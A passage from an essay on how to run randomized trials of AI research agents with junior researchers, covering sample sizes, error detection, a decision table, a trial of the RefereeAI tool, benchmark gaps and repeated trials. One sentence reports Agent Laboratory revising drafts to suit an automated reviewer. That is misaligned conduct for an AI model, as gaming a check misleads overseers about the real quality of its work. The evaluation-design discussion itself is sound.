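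Each test takes about eight hours, so each student would spend roughly 96 hours on the tests, or one day a week for 12 weeks. The laboratory already knows the answers, so the tests produce no new science. They make most sense as a replacement for training exercises that students would do anyway.

### How many tests are enough

A few tasks take far longer than the rest, so researchers usually compare the logarithms of working times. If the standard deviation in log time is 0.6, a test that typically takes 10 hours will take between 5.5 and 18 hours about two-thirds of the time. The confidence interval in METR's first trial implies a standard deviation of about 0.6 after adjustment for the forecasts.

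The number of tests needed in each arm is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² ÷ (ln 0.75)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent significance level, so an agent with no effect would produce a "significant" result one time in 20. The 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of the stated size. A 25 percent cut leaves 75 percent of the hours, and the natural logarithm of 0.75 is −0.288. The formula gives 2 × 7.85 × 0.36 ÷ 0.0828, or about 68.3, which rounds up to 69 tests per arm, and the design has 72.

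If the measured reduction were 25 percent, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 9 to 38 percent. Smaller reductions take far more data to detect, with a 10 percent reduction requiring about 510 tests per arm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5 percent for new causal claims, which would raise the number of tests needed to detect a 25 percent reduction from 69 to 116 per arm.

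The formula treats all the tests as independent, but the same student does 12 of them. Some students are faster than others at everything. This does little harm here because every student works both ways, so a fast student speeds up both arms equally. It would do a lot of harm if some students always had the agent and others never did. The usual correction then multiplies the sample by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

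where m is the number of tests per student and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between students. With 12 tests each and a ρ of 0.2, the multiplier is 3.2. The trial would need 221 tests per arm, or 19 students in each group.

Students may also differ in how much the agent helps them, and having everyone work both ways does not remove that problem. Suppose the typical saving is 25 percent, but about two-thirds of students fall between no saving and a saving of 44 percent. That corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.3 in the log-scale effect. The uncertainty in the average effect is then

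variance = 0.3² ÷ students + 4 × 0.6² ÷ tests

For 12 students and 144 tests, this is 0.0075 + 0.01. If the effect were the same for every student, the first term would be zero and the chance of detecting the effect would be about 82 percent. Because the effect varies between students, the chance is below 60 percent. Raising it to about 80 percent would take 240 tests with 20 students (12 each), or about 480 with the original 12 (40 each). A programme that wants to know about future students should therefore recruit more students before it gives each one more tests.

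The design is worse at detecting differences in errors than differences in hours. It would probably detect a rise from 10 to 28 percent in the share of tests with a missed serious error, but detecting a rise from 10 to 20 percent would take almost 200 tests per arm. Even if seven of the 72 tests in each arm had such an error, the true rate could still be about 10 percentage points higher with the agent than without it, so the laboratory should not treat a tie as proof that the agent is safe.

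It is weaker still on learning. The later test shows what students retained from individual pieces of work. To find out whether a year with an agent produces a weaker scientist, a programme would have to give the agent to some students for the year and withhold it from others. With six students in each group, it could reliably detect only a gap of about 1.6 standard deviations or more. Detecting a gap of 0.74, the size Shen and Tamkin found, would take 29 people per group. Ratkovic, Gschwend and colleagues (2025) had the same problem in *Harnessing GPT for Enhanced Academic Writing*, where they randomly gave GPT-4 to some of 22 early-career social scientists at a three-day writing event. With equal groups, a trial of that size can reliably detect only a difference of about 1.2 standard deviations or more. Several departments would need to pool their students to measure the effect on learning.

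### Adding experts from other fields

The laboratory could give the same 12 ideas to 12 experienced scientists who lack the technical training, such as ecologists who have never built a classifier. Comparing them with the students would show whether scientific judgement makes up for unfamiliarity with the method. If the scientists saved hours and missed few errors while the students missed many, the laboratory would have good reason to treat the two groups differently.

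Showing that the agent helps one group more than the other is harder than showing that it helps at all. If students saved 25 percent of their hours, experts would have to save about half of theirs for a study with 12 people in each group to detect the difference reliably.

The laboratory should write down how it will respond to each pattern of results before it sees any. A reasonable version is below. "Errors" includes wrong decisions to keep or drop an idea.

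| Hours to an accepted result | Errors | Unaided performance | Junior researchers | Cross-domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly fewer | No more | No lower | Use | Use |
| Clearly fewer | No more | Lower | Only for methods they have already mastered | Use |
| Clearly fewer | More | Any | Only where a mechanical check exists | Only with such a check or a specialist's review |
| About the same | No more | No lower | Optional, but not worth much money | Optional, but not worth much money |
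| About the same | More | Any | None | None |
| More | Any | Any | None | None |

The second row treats students and experts differently because only the students are there to learn. If hours stay about the same and only unaided performance falls, students should not use the agent, and experts have little reason to. Hours should count as "about the same" only if the confidence interval rules out a worthwhile saving. An interval from 10 percent more hours to 35 percent fewer does not rule one out, so the laboratory needs more data.

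With little extra effort, the laboratory can test whether the students' direction improves the results by also having the agent work on each of the 12 ideas several times without them.

### A two-year trial with young economists

*Evaluating an AI-Powered Research Development Tool for Academic Productivity and Well-being* (Polanco-Jimenez and Sevilla, 2026), a registered trial from KU Leuven and the London School of Economics, will follow junior researchers for much longer. The first registration, in January, set a target of 128 participants, mainly doctoral students and junior female economists. Half would receive RefereeAI, a set of tools that gives structured feedback on papers, and half would get feedback from a general-purpose AI. The trial was to run from February 2026 to June 2028. Its main outcomes were papers submitted, papers published, job satisfaction and satisfaction with work-life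 balance.

The researchers revised the plan in April 2026. They now plan to start on 11 May and aim to recruit 504 doctoral students and economists of any gender within five years of their doctorate. The main outcomes now include how often editors reject a paper without sending it to reviewers, and how often journals invite the author to revise and resubmit. An invitation to revise is a better sign of quality than a submission, because reviewers have usually read the paper. Rejections by editors may fall simply because the writing has improved.

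Under the revised plan, the trial compares RefereeAI with young economists' usual tools, which may include general-purpose LLMs, so it will not show whether AI itself helps them. If the two groups do equally well, RefereeAI adds little to the tools economists already have, but those tools could still be very useful. If the RefereeAI group does better, a department has a reason to buy it. This comparison is useful to a buyer, but the difference between two AI tools is probably smaller than the difference between AI and no AI, so detecting it takes more participants. The comparison group's tools will also change during the trial as general-purpose models improve.

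Another problem is that the comparison group, which is on a waiting list, gets RefereeAI after 12 months, but the researchers plan to measure outcomes over 24. By the end, the trial will be comparing people who have had the tool for two years with people who have had it for one. Journals are slow, so many of the decisions that matter will arrive in the second year, when both groups have the tool.

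None of the listed outcomes measures hours, missed errors or unaided performance. A secondary outcome is a quality score from RefereeAI's own "Editor Agent". The RefereeAI group may have spent two years revising papers to suit that tool, as Agent Laboratory revised its drafts to suit an automated reviewer. The researchers acknowledge that the score measures "algorithmic compliance", not scientific validity.

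Still, the trial can measure effects on careers that a 12-week test would miss. The researchers will also compare doctoral students with more experienced economists to see whether AI feedback narrows or widens the gap between them.

### What benchmarks leave out

Running a trial is expensive, so most evaluations use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. *From Task Executors to Research Partners* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2025) reviewed benchmarks of AI in preclinical biomedical research and found 14 that met its criteria. All of them tested separate skills, such as answering questions about papers or planning an experiment.

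Weidener and colleagues give the example of a postdoc who explores heart data on Monday, refines a hypothesis on Tuesday and changes the experiment on Thursday because of the budget. An agent could score well on each step and still forget Tuesday's hypothesis by Thursday. They propose measuring four things that the benchmarks omit:

- whether the agent asks useful questions and accepts correction
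- whether earlier decisions carry through to later stages
- whether it remembers the project after a gap of days
- how researchers experience the work, including whether they trust the agent about as much as it deserves

These measures would help explain why an agent failed. A student who has to explain the whole project to the agent again every Monday will lose hours, and the cause will be visible in the log. But an agent could remember everything, converse well and still get the analysis wrong, so the measures cannot replace an expert's check of the result. Weidener and colleagues work at Bio Protocol, which builds research agents, and may favour the qualities that developers can improve.

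A laboratory could get better data on errors by planting mistakes in an agent's output and checking whether its students find them. Every student would then face the same errors, and the laboratory would not have to wait for the agent to make them. One of the 14 benchmarks already tests whether LLMs can find serious mistakes planted in published laboratory procedures, and Queen and colleagues planted mistakes in a finished paper.

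Emami and colleagues address the objection that studying people and agents together isn't worth the effort. On this view, a scientist working with an agent must outperform both a team of people and a team of agents by enough to justify the measurement. They suggest starting with surveys, logs and case studies, and running a full comparison only if those look promising. This is reasonable for a laboratory choosing among ten agents, but riskier as a way of ruling agents out, because an agent that irritates users could still save them time.

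They also propose three cheap substitutes for measuring people directly. For "Review Time", an LLM judges how concise the agent's questions are and how long-winded its documents are. "Intervention Density" measures how much a person changes the agent's work before finalising it. "Simulated Oracle Synergy" has a stronger LLM play the scientist and tests how well the agent uses its criticism.

All three would be misleading in a test with junior researchers. A student who misses every error changes nothing, so a low Intervention Density could mean either that the agent's work was excellent or that the student didn't check it. A stronger LLM may notice problems that a first-year student would not, and the test needs to measure the student's ability to notice them. The laboratory can easily replace Review Time by timing the student.

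### When the agent changes before the results arrive

A serious objection to long trials is that developers may release several new versions of an agent before the trial ends, so the results may no longer apply. METR, for example, thought the slowdown in its first trial had probably reversed within a year.

Short, repeated trials are a partial answer. Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, tested an AI tutor in English secondary schools in four weeks. They randomly assigned students either to the tutor or to half an hour a week of revision with any other resources they liked. Students with the tutor scored 0.33 standard deviations higher on the last test. Only 644 of the 929 students who took the first test also took the last one, and more of the dropouts were from the comparison group, so the estimate is provisional, but schools received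 it while they could still use it.

Harrison and colleagues call such a product a "moving intervention". They recommend repeating small randomised trials as it changes and combining the results. A graduate programme could run the 12-week test with each new class. It should use the same version of the agent throughout each round, as *Principles and Guidelines* advises, and record the version, the instructions and the rules students followed.

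Combining rounds gives a more precise average, but it won't easily show whether this year's agent is better than last year's. Even if the agent's effect were the same for every student, the difference between two rounds of 144 tests would be statistically significant only if the new version appeared to cut the remaining hours by about another 24 percent. A laboratory that wants to compare versions should test both in the same round.

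Time measurements depend heavily on the model and may be out of date within months. Findings on whether students can catch a planted error, or explain an analysis six weeks later, should last longer because they depend more on the students and how they work. Better models could still change these findings by making errors rarer and harder to spot, which is a reason to replace the planted errors in each round with ones the current agent makes.
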